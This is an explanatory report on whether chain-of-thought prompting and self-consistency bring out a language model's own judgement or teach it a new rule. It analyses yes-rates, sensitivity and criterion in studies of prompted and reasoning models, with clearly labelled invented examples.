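# Do chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency reveal a language model's own judgement, or teach it a new answering rule?

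## What are chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, and what might they reveal?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and self-consistency are two ways of getting answers from a large language model without retraining it. In CoT prompting, the user gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the model does this many times for the same question, with different reasoning each time, and the user keeps the most frequent answer. Researchers at Google introduced both methods in 2022, and the methods became known for their results on arithmetic word problems. People also use them on judgement tasks, in which the model gives a verdict, usually yes or no, on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a conclusion follows. The verdicts often change when the model reasons first, and it is not obvious what such a change is evidence of.

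### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) writes this as a function π_θ from any finite sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The prompt is the start of that sequence. To produce an answer, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

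The output depends partly on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4. Greedy decoding always gives "yes". Sampling gives "yes" 60% of the time at T = 1 and about 69% at T = 0.5.

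A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question. Prompting with no demonstrations is zero-shot, and prompting with a few is few-shot. Neither changes the model's weights, so a demonstration can affect the next-token probabilities only by being part of the text they depend on. This can still be a kind of learning. *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a survey by Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), describes how training on a huge body of text can give a network a second learning procedure, which runs in its activations while the weights are frozen.

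### The procedures

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took ordinary few-shot prompting, where each demonstration pairs a question with an answer, and put the working in between. One of their demonstrations asks whether a pear would sink in water. The chain of thought gives the density of a pear as about 0.6 g/cm³, notes that this is less than water, and concludes that the pear would float, so the answer is no. The procedure runs as follows:

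1. Write a handful of such triples (question, chain of thought, answer) by hand. For most of the arithmetic tests Wei and colleagues used eight.
2. Put them in front of the new question.
3. Let the model continue the text by greedy decoding. A capable model writes a chain in the same style and closes with "the answer is" and an answer.
4. Read off the answer.

On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answered 17.9% correctly with ordinary demonstrations and 56.9% with demonstrations that included chains of thought. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains.

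Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the demonstrations and called the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes some reasoning. The second prompt is the question, that reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. On MultiArith, another arithmetic set, this raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%, while eight worked demonstrations gave 93.0%. Kojima and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their method removes "the confounding factor of in-context learning".

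Their results also show that the wording of the answer cue can greatly change a model's score on yes/no questions. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions, the same model without any reasoning scored 12.7% with one cue and 54.3% with the plain cue "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably reflects outputs that the scoring program could not read as a yes or a no.

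Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They kept the CoT prompt but replaced greedy decoding with sampling (for PaLM, at a temperature of 0.7, restricted to the 40 most probable tokens at each step). They sampled m outputs, discarded the reasoning, and took a majority vote over the final answers a₁ to a_m, choosing the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). With 40 samples per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples to reduce computation.

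One yes/no example from Wang and colleagues shows how voting over sampled answers can change a model's answer. The question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US Albany. PaLM answered yes under greedy decoding, but two sampled chains gave Albany, New York as the larger city and ended in no. The sampled answers are correct, though Wang and colleagues point out that one of the chains contains incorrect population figures.

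Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency can have opposite effects on accuracy. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with ordinary demonstrations, 79.1% with chains of thought, and 86.3% when the answer was chosen by a vote among several chains. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the model began to answer yes more or less often.

### What "elicits" assumes

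Wei and colleagues wrote in their title that CoT prompting "elicits" reasoning, which implies that the ability is already there. Kojima and colleagues similarly wrote of knowledge hidden inside the models, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) still summarizes their result as a sign of latent reasoning capabilities that the right prompt can unlock. But Wei and colleagues also wrote that they aimed to "endow" models with the ability to generate a chain of thought, and that models can learn from a few examples. Eliciting an ability and endowing a model with one are different claims about where the ability comes from. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy, so they did not have to decide between these claims, and they left open whether the network is "actually" reasoning.

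"Elicitation" is also used in a weaker sense. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* defines the elicitation problem as finding the prompt that maximises some measure of how useful the model's outputs are. By that definition, a prompt that taught the model an entirely new rule would count as a success.

The ambiguity matters little for arithmetic. Eight solved problems cannot teach a model all of arithmetic, so a model that goes on to solve hundreds of new ones must already have had most of the skill. The ambiguity matters more for a judgement task, because two examples are enough to convey a rule for when to say yes.

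In this report, elicitation means bringing out a judgement or an ability that the model already has. A latent judgement is a verdict that the model's internal state supports before the prompt supplies a rule for reaching it. Such a verdict should be detectable without worked examples, for instance in the probabilities the model assigns to sentences or in its internal activations. A model may not have a latent judgement on every item.

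AI safety researchers make a similar distinction in their work on eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. A model that has inferred from the demonstrations what its questioner counts as a yes is closer to a human simulator.

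### A constructed example

The item below is invented, and so are the answers; no model produced them.

> A: The bakery on Mill Street was closed on Monday.
> B: Nobody could buy bread on Mill Street on Monday.

The question is "Can we infer B from A?" Asked zero-shot, the model answers no.

Now the prompt opens with two worked demonstrations, both of valid inferences. In the first, A is "Ana bought a red bicycle" and B is "Ana bought a bicycle". The reasoning given is that a red bicycle is a bicycle, so the answer is yes. In the second, A is "Every lamp in the hall is lit" and B is "The lamp by the hall door is lit". The reasoning given is that the lamp by the door is one of the lamps in the hall, so the answer is again yes. The bakery question follows, and this time the model writes that a bakery sells bread, that a closed bakery sells nothing, and that nobody could therefore buy bread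 there, and it answers yes.

Finally, the user keeps the two demonstrations and samples five answers. Four chains resemble the one above and end in yes. The fifth includes the statement that another shop on the street might sell bread, and ends in no. The final answer is yes, by four votes to one.

B does not strictly follow from A, but many people would accept the inference in everyday conversation. Was the model already inclined to answer yes, or did the prompt create that inclination?

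### Four explanations of the changed answer

If the prompts elicit a judgement the model already had, then its state already supported a yes, in the everyday sense of "infer", but the bare question didn't bring it out. Some sign of that yes should then be measurable before the model sees any demonstration. The choice of demonstrations should also matter little, provided they make the task clear, so two examples that end in no should still lead the model to answer yes about the bakery.

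An induced rule is a way of mapping questions to answers that the model picks up from the prompt. The bicycle and the lamps fit several rules, including "say yes if B must be true whenever A is" and "say yes if some plausible sentence links A to B". The second, looser rule gives yes for the bakery. If the model took its rule from the prompt, swapping the demonstrations should change its verdicts to match, even on diagnostic items, where the latent judgement and the induced rule predict different answers. Kojima and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter a lot. Their GPT-3 model solved 88.2% of MultiArith problems after worked arithmetic examples, but only 27.0% after worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense test. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, it solved 78.7%.

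A simpler possibility is response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the item. Two chains that end in "yes" may make the model more likely to answer "yes" the third time. If so, the yes-rate (the share of all items to which the model answers "yes", correctly or not) should rise on items where the correct answer is "no" as well as those where it is "yes". In signal detection terms, the criterion for saying "yes" would fall while sensitivity to the difference between the items stayed the same.

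Chain-of-thought prompting could also improve answers by giving the model more computation, without revealing a judgement it already had or teaching it a new rule. The network runs once for each token in the chain, and each token becomes input for the next run. A judgement that takes several steps may not exist anywhere in the model until it has written those steps down. If this explanation is right, any prompt that produces real reasoning should have an effect, with or without demonstrations, and the effect should be larger on items that need more steps. Arithmetic results fit the second prediction. Wei and colleagues found that chains more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, but brought little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, on problems that take a single step.

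These explanations can all be true of the same answer. The demonstrations might supply the loose rule, the chain might supply the steps for applying it, and the repeated "yes" might decide a close case. Reading the chain doesn't establish which explanations apply. Wei and colleagues say the chain suggests how the model "might have arrived" at an answer, but they leave a full account of the computation as an open question.

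Many current models have a setting for reasoning, which makes its effect easier to isolate. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how much it thinks before it answers. In one test, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". With thinking switched on, yes answers to items of this kind fell by 28.2 percentage points in the open model Qwen3-8B. In GPT-5, they fell by 20.6 points between the lowest and the highest effort setting. Of 40 open models, 30 shifted towards the literal reading of "some" or "or", and four shifted the other way. Demonstrations cannot explain a difference between two settings of one model. A general bias towards "no" doesn't fully explain the shift either, because it also appeared in a three-way choice without yes/no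 labels, although that version also changed the wording of the question.

When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of thinking, it answered yes 37.2 points more often than it did without thinking. When they stopped it after 1,024 tokens, it answered yes 21.8 points less often than it did without thinking. It is hard to say which of these verdicts is the model's own, and Kou and colleagues do not claim to know. They also forced answers at successive points in finished chains, and they call that procedure "an intervention on the trace, not a readout of a hidden interpretation".

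### Prompted answers as evidence

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting is behavioural science, a way to study a model through language, the model's native interface. If they are right, the worked examples in a prompt are part of the stimulus, and researchers have to account for them as psychologists account for the instructions they give subjects.

How much that matters depends on what the answers are for. *Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a primer for social scientists who use models to label texts, presents few-shot CoT with a majority vote as one available technique. A researcher with a coding scheme wants the model to pick up a rule from the examples, so it makes no difference whether the model already judged texts that way. But if a researcher concludes that a model represents "closed bakery" as implying "no bread" because it accepts the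 bakery inference, that conclusion would be weakened if the model had picked up the rule from the examples.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret results of this kind. In the SCAN test, a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Russin and colleagues report that a GPT-3 model scored 16.7% with a standard prompt, while performance reached 99.7% with newer prompting methods. On one reading, an ability that depends so much on the prompt is fragile and reflects no genuine competence. Russin and colleagues reply that human performance also depends heavily on instructions, so it is unfair to count this dependence against the model alone. Their reply works for SCAN because each command has one correct output, and a lucky rule would not produce thousands of correct outputs. However, a lucky rule could produce a yes on a single inference item.

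Experimenters who work with people take precautions against this. For *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), human annotators judged whether one text makes another true, false or neither. The instructions explained the labels using examples only from kinds of inference that the study did not cover, so as not to "implicitly train" the annotators. The two demonstrations before the bakery question were solved inferences of the kind being tested, so they would not have met that standard.

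## What does a higher yes-rate show?

A higher yes-rate shows only that the model answers yes more often. The extra yes answers may fall on items whose correct answer is yes, on items whose correct answer is no, or on both. To find out, a researcher has to use an answer key to count the yes answers separately for each kind of item.

The hit rate, H, is how often the model answers yes when the correct answer is yes. The false-alarm rate, FA, is how often it answers yes when the correct answer is no. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, the yes-rate is the average of H and FA, and accuracy is the average of H and 1 − FA. A perfect model and a coin flip therefore both have a yes-rate of 50%.

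### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, converts H and FA into two numbers that are more informative. It assumes that each item gives the model some evidence for yes, and that the model answers yes when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence varies across items and forms two overlapping bell curves, one for items whose correct answer is yes and one for items whose correct answer is no. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means that the model is conservative and needs more evidence before it answers yes.

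d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the threshold. If the curves are centred at +d′/2 and −d′/2 and the threshold is at c, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Therefore z(H) − z(FA) = d′ and z(H) + z(FA) = −2c.

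Suppose a test has 100 items that deserve yes and 100 that deserve no. The figures below are invented.

| | H | FA | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.30 | 45% | 65% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After prompting | 0.80 | 0.54 | 67% | 63% | 0.74 | −0.47 |
| Alternative result | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

In the zero-shot row, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 0.78. After prompting, the model accepts 20 more of the items that deserve yes, but also 24 more of the items that deserve no. It says yes much more often but is no better at telling the two kinds apart. The small drop in d′ is within sampling error, since the standard error of d′ is nearly 0.2 with 100 items of each kind. In the last row, the hit rate is again 0.80, but false alarms have fallen and d′ has more than doubled. A researcher who tested only items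 that deserve yes would see the yes-rate rise from 60% to 80% in both cases.

Accuracy too can rise when only the criterion changes. A very conservative model with H = 0.30 and FA = 0.10 scores 60%. If its criterion drops until H = 0.65 and FA = 0.35, it scores 65%, while d′ stays at about 0.76. So a rise in both yes-rate and accuracy doesn't show that the model has become better at telling the items apart.

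All these measures depend on the answer key. A yes to the bakery question is a false alarm if the key follows strict logic but a hit if it follows everyday inference. A prompt that moved a model from one reading to the other could change its measured d′ even if the model applied both readings equally well.

### A test with computed evidence

On an ordinary benchmark, c is relative to that benchmark's own mix of easy and hard items, so a c of +0.3 on one test and a c of +0.3 on another need not mean the same thing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FLIPACT to get around this. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule computes both the answer and the strength of the evidence for it:

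ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the state of the thing being changed, as a whole number with 0 as normal. The tool pushes the state in a direction δ (+1 or −1) by μ steps, from one to three. ΔU is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state, and the correct answer is yes when ΔU is above zero. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier adds two steps of moisture, so ΔU = 2 − 0 = +2 and the answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, with v = +3, the same humidifier gives ΔU = 3 − 5 = −2, and the answer is no. Language models supplied the tools' properties, but not the answers. Of the 1,880 questions, 1,256 belong to pairs like this one, in which the same tool is right in one state and wrong in the other, so knowing what a tool is for isn't enough to answer them.

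Dong and colleagues put the questions to 44 open models, 39 of them with reasoning switched off, and fitted a curve to each model's yes-rate:

P(yes | ΔU) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The logistic function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The slope a measures sensitivity, and the criterion is τ, the score at which the curve crosses one half. The boundary between yes and no is at zero for every model, so a model with a positive τ answers yes less often than the rule warrants.

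Most models were conservative, with a positive τ in 18 of the 21 reasoning-off models for which Dong and colleagues could determine it well. The median yes-rate was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful ones. A model with those two rates would have a d′ of about 0.96 and a c of about +0.56.

The curve only roughly describes what the models did. Their yes-rates jumped between ΔU = −1 and ΔU = 0 and were flat on either side, so the models responded to whether a tool pushed in the right direction and hardly at all to how much it helped. In nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of τ.

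Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a model family, and it correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other tests of whether a model should act. The criterion, τ, varied less regularly. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, with the same number of parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. Dong and colleagues also found that a model's τ was a poor predictor of its c on the other tests, with a correlation of practically zero on two of the four. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's criterion on one judgement task will hold on another.

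Dong and colleagues ran ten models with reasoning off and on, which is close to comparing them without and with CoT prompting. Reasoning raised sensitivity significantly in the four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. It moved the criterion significantly towards yes in four models, three of which had more than 4 billion parameters. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B was readier to say yes (its τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57) but no better at judging when to say it (its slope went from 0.57 to 0.53).

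Single answers would not have shown this. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B rejected a rivet gun both for a loose joint, where it helps, and for a jammed one, where it harms. With reasoning, it accepted the rivet gun for the loose joint only. This pair of answers suggests better discrimination, but discrimination did not improve over the whole test. Reasoning also doesn't always make a model say yes more often. Qwen3-8B said yes more readily to questions about tools when it reasoned, but in the experiment by Kou and colleagues, the same model accepted fewer inferences from "some" when it could reason first.

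### Reversing the question

A low yes-rate can have two causes that the criterion lumps together. The model may need a lot of evidence before it endorses something, or it may tend to produce the word "No" whatever the question. To separate them, Dong and colleagues asked 16 of the models the same questions with the polarity reversed, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" Now a No endorses the tool. They rescored the answers accordingly and fitted the curve again. A preference for No makes a model look conservative under the original wording and permissive under the reversed one:

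τ(original) = τ_d + b

τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

The evidence threshold τ_d is the average of the two crossing points, and the preference b for the word "No" is half the difference between them.

Qwen3.5-9B seemed very conservative under the original wording, with a τ of +3.37. Splitting τ gives a b of +3.04 and a τ_d of only +0.32, so almost all of its apparent caution was a preference for No. Gemma-2-27b had a τ of +2.50, with a b of −0.30 and a τ_d of +2.80. For most tools, it answered No when asked whether using them was wise and Yes when asked whether using them was a mistake. Four of the 16 models owed their conservative criterion to a preference for No, and the other twelve remained conservative without it. The reversed questions gave noisier data, and some of the reversed fits failed for a few models, so the individual values are less certain than the division between the two groups.

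Researchers have to word reversed questions carefully. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They negated some questions with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and others with a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). The two forms are logically the same, but English speakers often use the second to invite agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the prefixed questions and 84.5% of those with "not". An experimenter who reversed the question with "not" would have mistaken this ambiguity for a preference for Yes.

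### Moving the criterion by itself

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. They found the vector by training a small classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would answer yes or no. They did not use the correct answers in this training.

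Dong and colleagues measured the effect of steering on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model has to decide whether a request needs a tool. Steering raised the share of requests on which Mistral-Small-24B called a tool from 37% to 55%, and moved the criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about three points. The criterion moved the same way in all five models of the main experiment, although in phi-4 the shift did not replicate on held-out examples. Sensitivity, d′, stayed roughly the same, partly because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its starting value.

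A second experiment gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them without steering on questions they had not trained on. Qwen3-8B's criterion, τ, went from +2.33 to −2.11. The criterion moved towards yes in the other three as well. The slope did not change significantly in any of the four, though for two of them the data could not exclude a change of more than 0.12. Accuracy nevertheless rose by one to five points, because all four models had started out too reluctant to say yes. Reversing the wording showed that most of the shift was a preference for the word Yes.

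On other benchmarks, where some of the models already said yes too readily, the same training usually lowered accuracy, by almost ten points in the worst case. So a prompt that only made a model readier to say yes could look helpful on one benchmark and harmful on another.

Training on the correct answers had a much larger effect, raising the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points. A rise in sensitivity can therefore come from teaching, and does not prove that a method elicited the model's own judgement.

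Even d′ can mislead when the criterion moves a long way. On QuestBench, where a model must say whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, the retrained Qwen3-8B had a d′ 0.72 higher than before, which would normally count as a large gain. But the formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and here they weren't. Dong and colleagues also computed the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't need that assumption. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item deserving yes has a larger log-probability margin in favour of yes than a randomly chosen item deserving no. It fell by 0.012, so the model ordered the items no better than before, and the gain in d′ was an artefact of the shift in criterion.

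### Which way do models lean?

The best-known evidence for a bias towards yes is from 2023 and concerns models that are now obsolete. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models and an early ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the 80 sentences were, and each model judged every sentence ten times. Overall, 74.7% of the answers were yes. (Other researchers dispute that such questions test what a model knows about grammar.) On a balanced test, yes-rate and accuracy are enough to recover H and FA, and from them d′ and c:

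| Model | Yes-rate | Accuracy | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

Text-davinci-003 has the lowest accuracy because it answered yes to nearly everything, but it also has the highest sensitivity (d′). With so few sentences, the difference in sensitivity may be chance, but there is no sign that the model discriminated worse than the other two.

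Later studies report the opposite tendency, toward "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification tasks on legal texts. In a neutral version, the model chose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In a yes/no version, it said whether the first option was right. In English, the yes/no version produced 31% to 203% more answers against the first option, depending on the model. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

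Braun concludes that models prefer the word No in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence is weak for the case where No signals agreement, which comes from the question "Do you disagree that...?". Braun compares the number of No answers to this question with the number of times the model had rejected the first option in the neutral version. But a No here accepts the first option, so that is the wrong baseline. A simpler check is to add the yes-rates for "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", which should total 100% if a model answers by content. In Braun's counts they total 126% for Llama-3.1-8B, 120% for Mistral-Small-24B, 128% for Gemma-2-27b, 130% for Llama-3.3-70B and 98% for GPT-4o. All the models except GPT-4o therefore said yes to both questions more often than they said no to both. Braun's finding that models accepted the first option less often when it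 came as a yes/no question still holds.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect of format. Five models, acting as survey respondents, judged statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They supported the statements in 74.5% of their ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, but in 60.7% of their yes-or-no answers. Support also fell when the answers were the digits 1 and 0, whichever digit stood for support, so the word "No" can't fully explain the drop.

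The same models also leaned towards No in a second task, where they judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. They answered yes to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time and to "Is this headline negative?" 40.7% of the time, which adds up to only 64%. Lu and colleagues included Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, which Braun had also tested, so the lean probably depends on the task and the wording as well as on the model.

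More recent models also differ in whether they lean towards yes or no. Hasan and colleagues computed each model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes, and subtracted its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. The result is +1 for a model that always says yes and −1 for one that always says no. It ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini at −0.34. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model leaned towards yes (+0.28) and the 14-billion-parameter model towards no (−0.39). These results are all zero-shot, with reasoning switched off or set as low as each model allowed.

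The strongly biased models also discriminated poorly. Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.8% overall by answering yes almost every time. Hasan and colleagues therefore rate each model by the lower of its two accuracies, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, the score expected from coin flips.

The same model can also lean towards yes or no depending on the test items and the prompt. In a 2025 cognitive science study, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models from four families on balanced sets of simple questions. With zero-shot prompts, all four families leaned towards yes on questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Three of the families leaned towards no on questions based on a short context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan, given that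 Chao is making Yan's job easier.

Bhatt and Ivanova removed most of this bias without changing the models. They used four fifths of the questions to measure how much more log-probability a model gave to yes than to no on average, then corrected its answers to the remaining fifth by that amount. This correction shifts every item's score equally, so it changes the criterion but not the order of the items. Mean accuracy still rose by 1% to 7% of its original value.

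They also tried a few-shot prompt with a one-line instruction and two demonstrations, one ending in yes and one in no. The bias shrank in three of the four families. It did not shrink in the fourth, MPT, where a slight lean towards yes on the questions about properties became a lean towards no.

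## Do few-shot reasoning prompts raise yes-rates?

Few-shot reasoning prompts raise the yes-rate in some models and lower it in others. The direction depends largely on how often a model answers yes to begin with. Most of the evidence comes from one study of 25 models, because researchers who compare prompts usually publish only accuracy. Readers can sometimes infer from accuracy whether the yes-rate rose or fell, but rarely by how much.

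### Twenty-five models on one logic test

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, asked models whether statements about sets were true. One such statement might be that there are sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B, B is an element of C, and C is an element of A. This is false because, in standard set theory, a chain of membership can't lead back to its start. Without the last clause, it would be true. A program generates the statements and checks them for such loops to find the answers. The researchers compared prompts on 756 statements, exactly half of them true.

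They compared five kinds of prompt on this test, and the table below covers four of them:

- Zero-shot: the question, with an instruction to answer only yes or no.
- Three-shot: the same, after three other statements with their yes/no answers but no reasoning.
- Zero-shot CoT: the question, with an instruction to reason step by step.
- Two-shot CoT: the same, after two statements with handwritten proofs or disproofs.

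The fifth was a longer zero-shot CoT prompt that told the model to answer as a professor of logic and to consider both proof and disproof. For 23 of the 25 models, the yes-rate was within five points of the rate with the shorter version.

The table gives the yes-rate for seven of the 25 models, with accuracy in brackets. The last row averages the published figures for all 25.

| Model | Zero-shot | Three-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Two-shot CoT |
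|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% (50.8%) | 52.9% (69.3%) | 39.6% (64.6%) | 43.7% (62.4%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.8% (62.2%) | 75.0% (71.3%) | 72.1% (64.6%) | 60.4% (71.2%) |
| Mistral Large, July 2024 | 42.3% (80.2%) | 57.5% (80.6%) | 58.5% (84.1%) | 61.4% (83.6%) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 48.7% (78.3%) | 62.7% (77.5%) | 56.6% (85.4%) | 56.7% (86.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 53.7% (82.0%) | 51.6% (88.6%) | 42.1% (90.5%) | 44.4% (94.4%) |
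| Mistral Large, November 2024 | 76.9% (72.4%) | 57.1% (77.2%) | 57.4% (87.4%) | 58.1% (86.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 97.2% (51.7%) | 48.9% (55.0%) | 98.3% (50.4%) | 73.8% (59.4%) |
| Average of 25 models | 54.6% (72.2%) | 59.7% (75.4%) | 55.4% (79.9%) | 54.9% (80.8%) |

Nine models had a zero-shot yes-rate below 50%, and all nine said yes more often with both three-shot prompts and two-shot CoT prompts. Of the 16 that started above 50%, 12 said yes less often with three-shot prompts and 14 with two-shot CoT. With two-shot CoT, the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so the average yes-rate barely changed, but the range across models narrowed from 0.8–97.2% to 41.0–73.8%. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that says yes to only 0.8% of statements has almost no room to go lower.

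Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. With 756 statements, a change of less than about five points could be due to chance. Many of the changes are far larger.

### What did the yes-rates converge on?

The spread may have narrowed because the prompts helped the models judge the statements correctly, which would bring their yes-rates closer to the true share of yes items. Or the models may have matched the share of yes answers in the demonstrations, whether or not they could tell which statements were true.

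Unfortunately, both explanations predict a yes-rate of about 50%, because half of the test statements are true and the demonstrations are balanced on average. The two-shot CoT prompts contain one true and one false statement. The three-shot prompts contain one of each, plus a third that is equally likely to be true or false.

If a model's yes-rate changed because it had become better at judging the statements, its accuracy should also have risen. With three-shot prompts, it often didn't. The July release of Mistral Large went from answering yes 42.3% of the time to 57.5%, but its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. These figures imply that the share of true statements it accepted rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, and the share of false ones from 12.1% to 26.9%. Its sensitivity, d′, stayed at about 1.8, while its criterion, c, fell from +0.29 to −0.28. The yes-rates of Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 70B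 also rose, by 30 and 23 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

A shift in criterion can look like better judgement, as with the November release of Mistral Large. With three demonstrations, its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.2%, but it accepted fewer true statements (84.3%, down from 99.3%) as well as fewer false ones (29.9%, down from 54.5%). Its yes-rate had been far too high, so lowering it was enough to improve accuracy.

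Matching the demonstrations doesn't fully explain the results either. With three-shot prompts, 24 of the 25 models had yes-rates above 50%, and the average was almost 60%. The January 2025 release of Mistral Small rose to 62.0% from 49.9%, which is almost exactly the rate both explanations predict. GPT-4o rose from 48.7% to 62.7% and became slightly less accurate. Claude 3 Haiku went from far too few yes answers to far too many. The demonstrations must have had some further effect that favoured yes, at least on these items.

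The random third demonstration would allow a more direct test. Some three-shot prompts contain two yes answers and one no, and the others one yes and two noes. If models match the mix of answers in the demonstrations, they should say yes more often after the first kind of prompt. Ibragimov and colleagues report only the combined rate, but they have published their evaluation data, so this comparison may be possible without running the models again.

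With CoT prompts, better judgement accounts for more of the convergence. On a balanced test, the yes-rate can't differ from 50% by more than the error rate, so a model that is 94.4% accurate must have a yes-rate between 44.4% and 55.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that accuracy with two-shot CoT. Its yes-rate was 44.4%, the lower limit, so practically all its remaining errors were rejections of true statements.

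### Reasoning without demonstrations

The zero-shot CoT prompt contains no worked answers for the model to imitate, yet it changed the yes-rate by a median of 15.7 points, up or down, from the plain zero-shot prompt. Adding two worked proofs to the CoT instruction then changed the yes-rate by a median of only 3.1 points. In 23 of the 25 models, the CoT prompts with and without proofs moved the yes-rate in the same direction from its plain zero-shot value.

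So most of the shift with few-shot CoT prompts also occurred when the model was only told to reason. This counts against the idea that the worked examples supplied the rule, at least for this task. So does accuracy, which averaged 79.9% without the proofs and 80.8% with them. In DeepSeek-V3, however, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 82.7% when Ibragimov and colleagues added the proofs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the weakest model, was an exception. It answered yes almost every time with or without the short instruction to reason, though the longer instruction cut its yes-rate to 35.6%. Three demonstrations without reasoning brought its yes-rate down to 48.9%, close to the share of yes answers in the demonstrations. But its accuracy was only 55.0%, and it answered yes to 53.9% of the true statements and 43.9% of the false ones. The model seems to have learned how often to answer yes without learning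 much about which statements to answer yes to.

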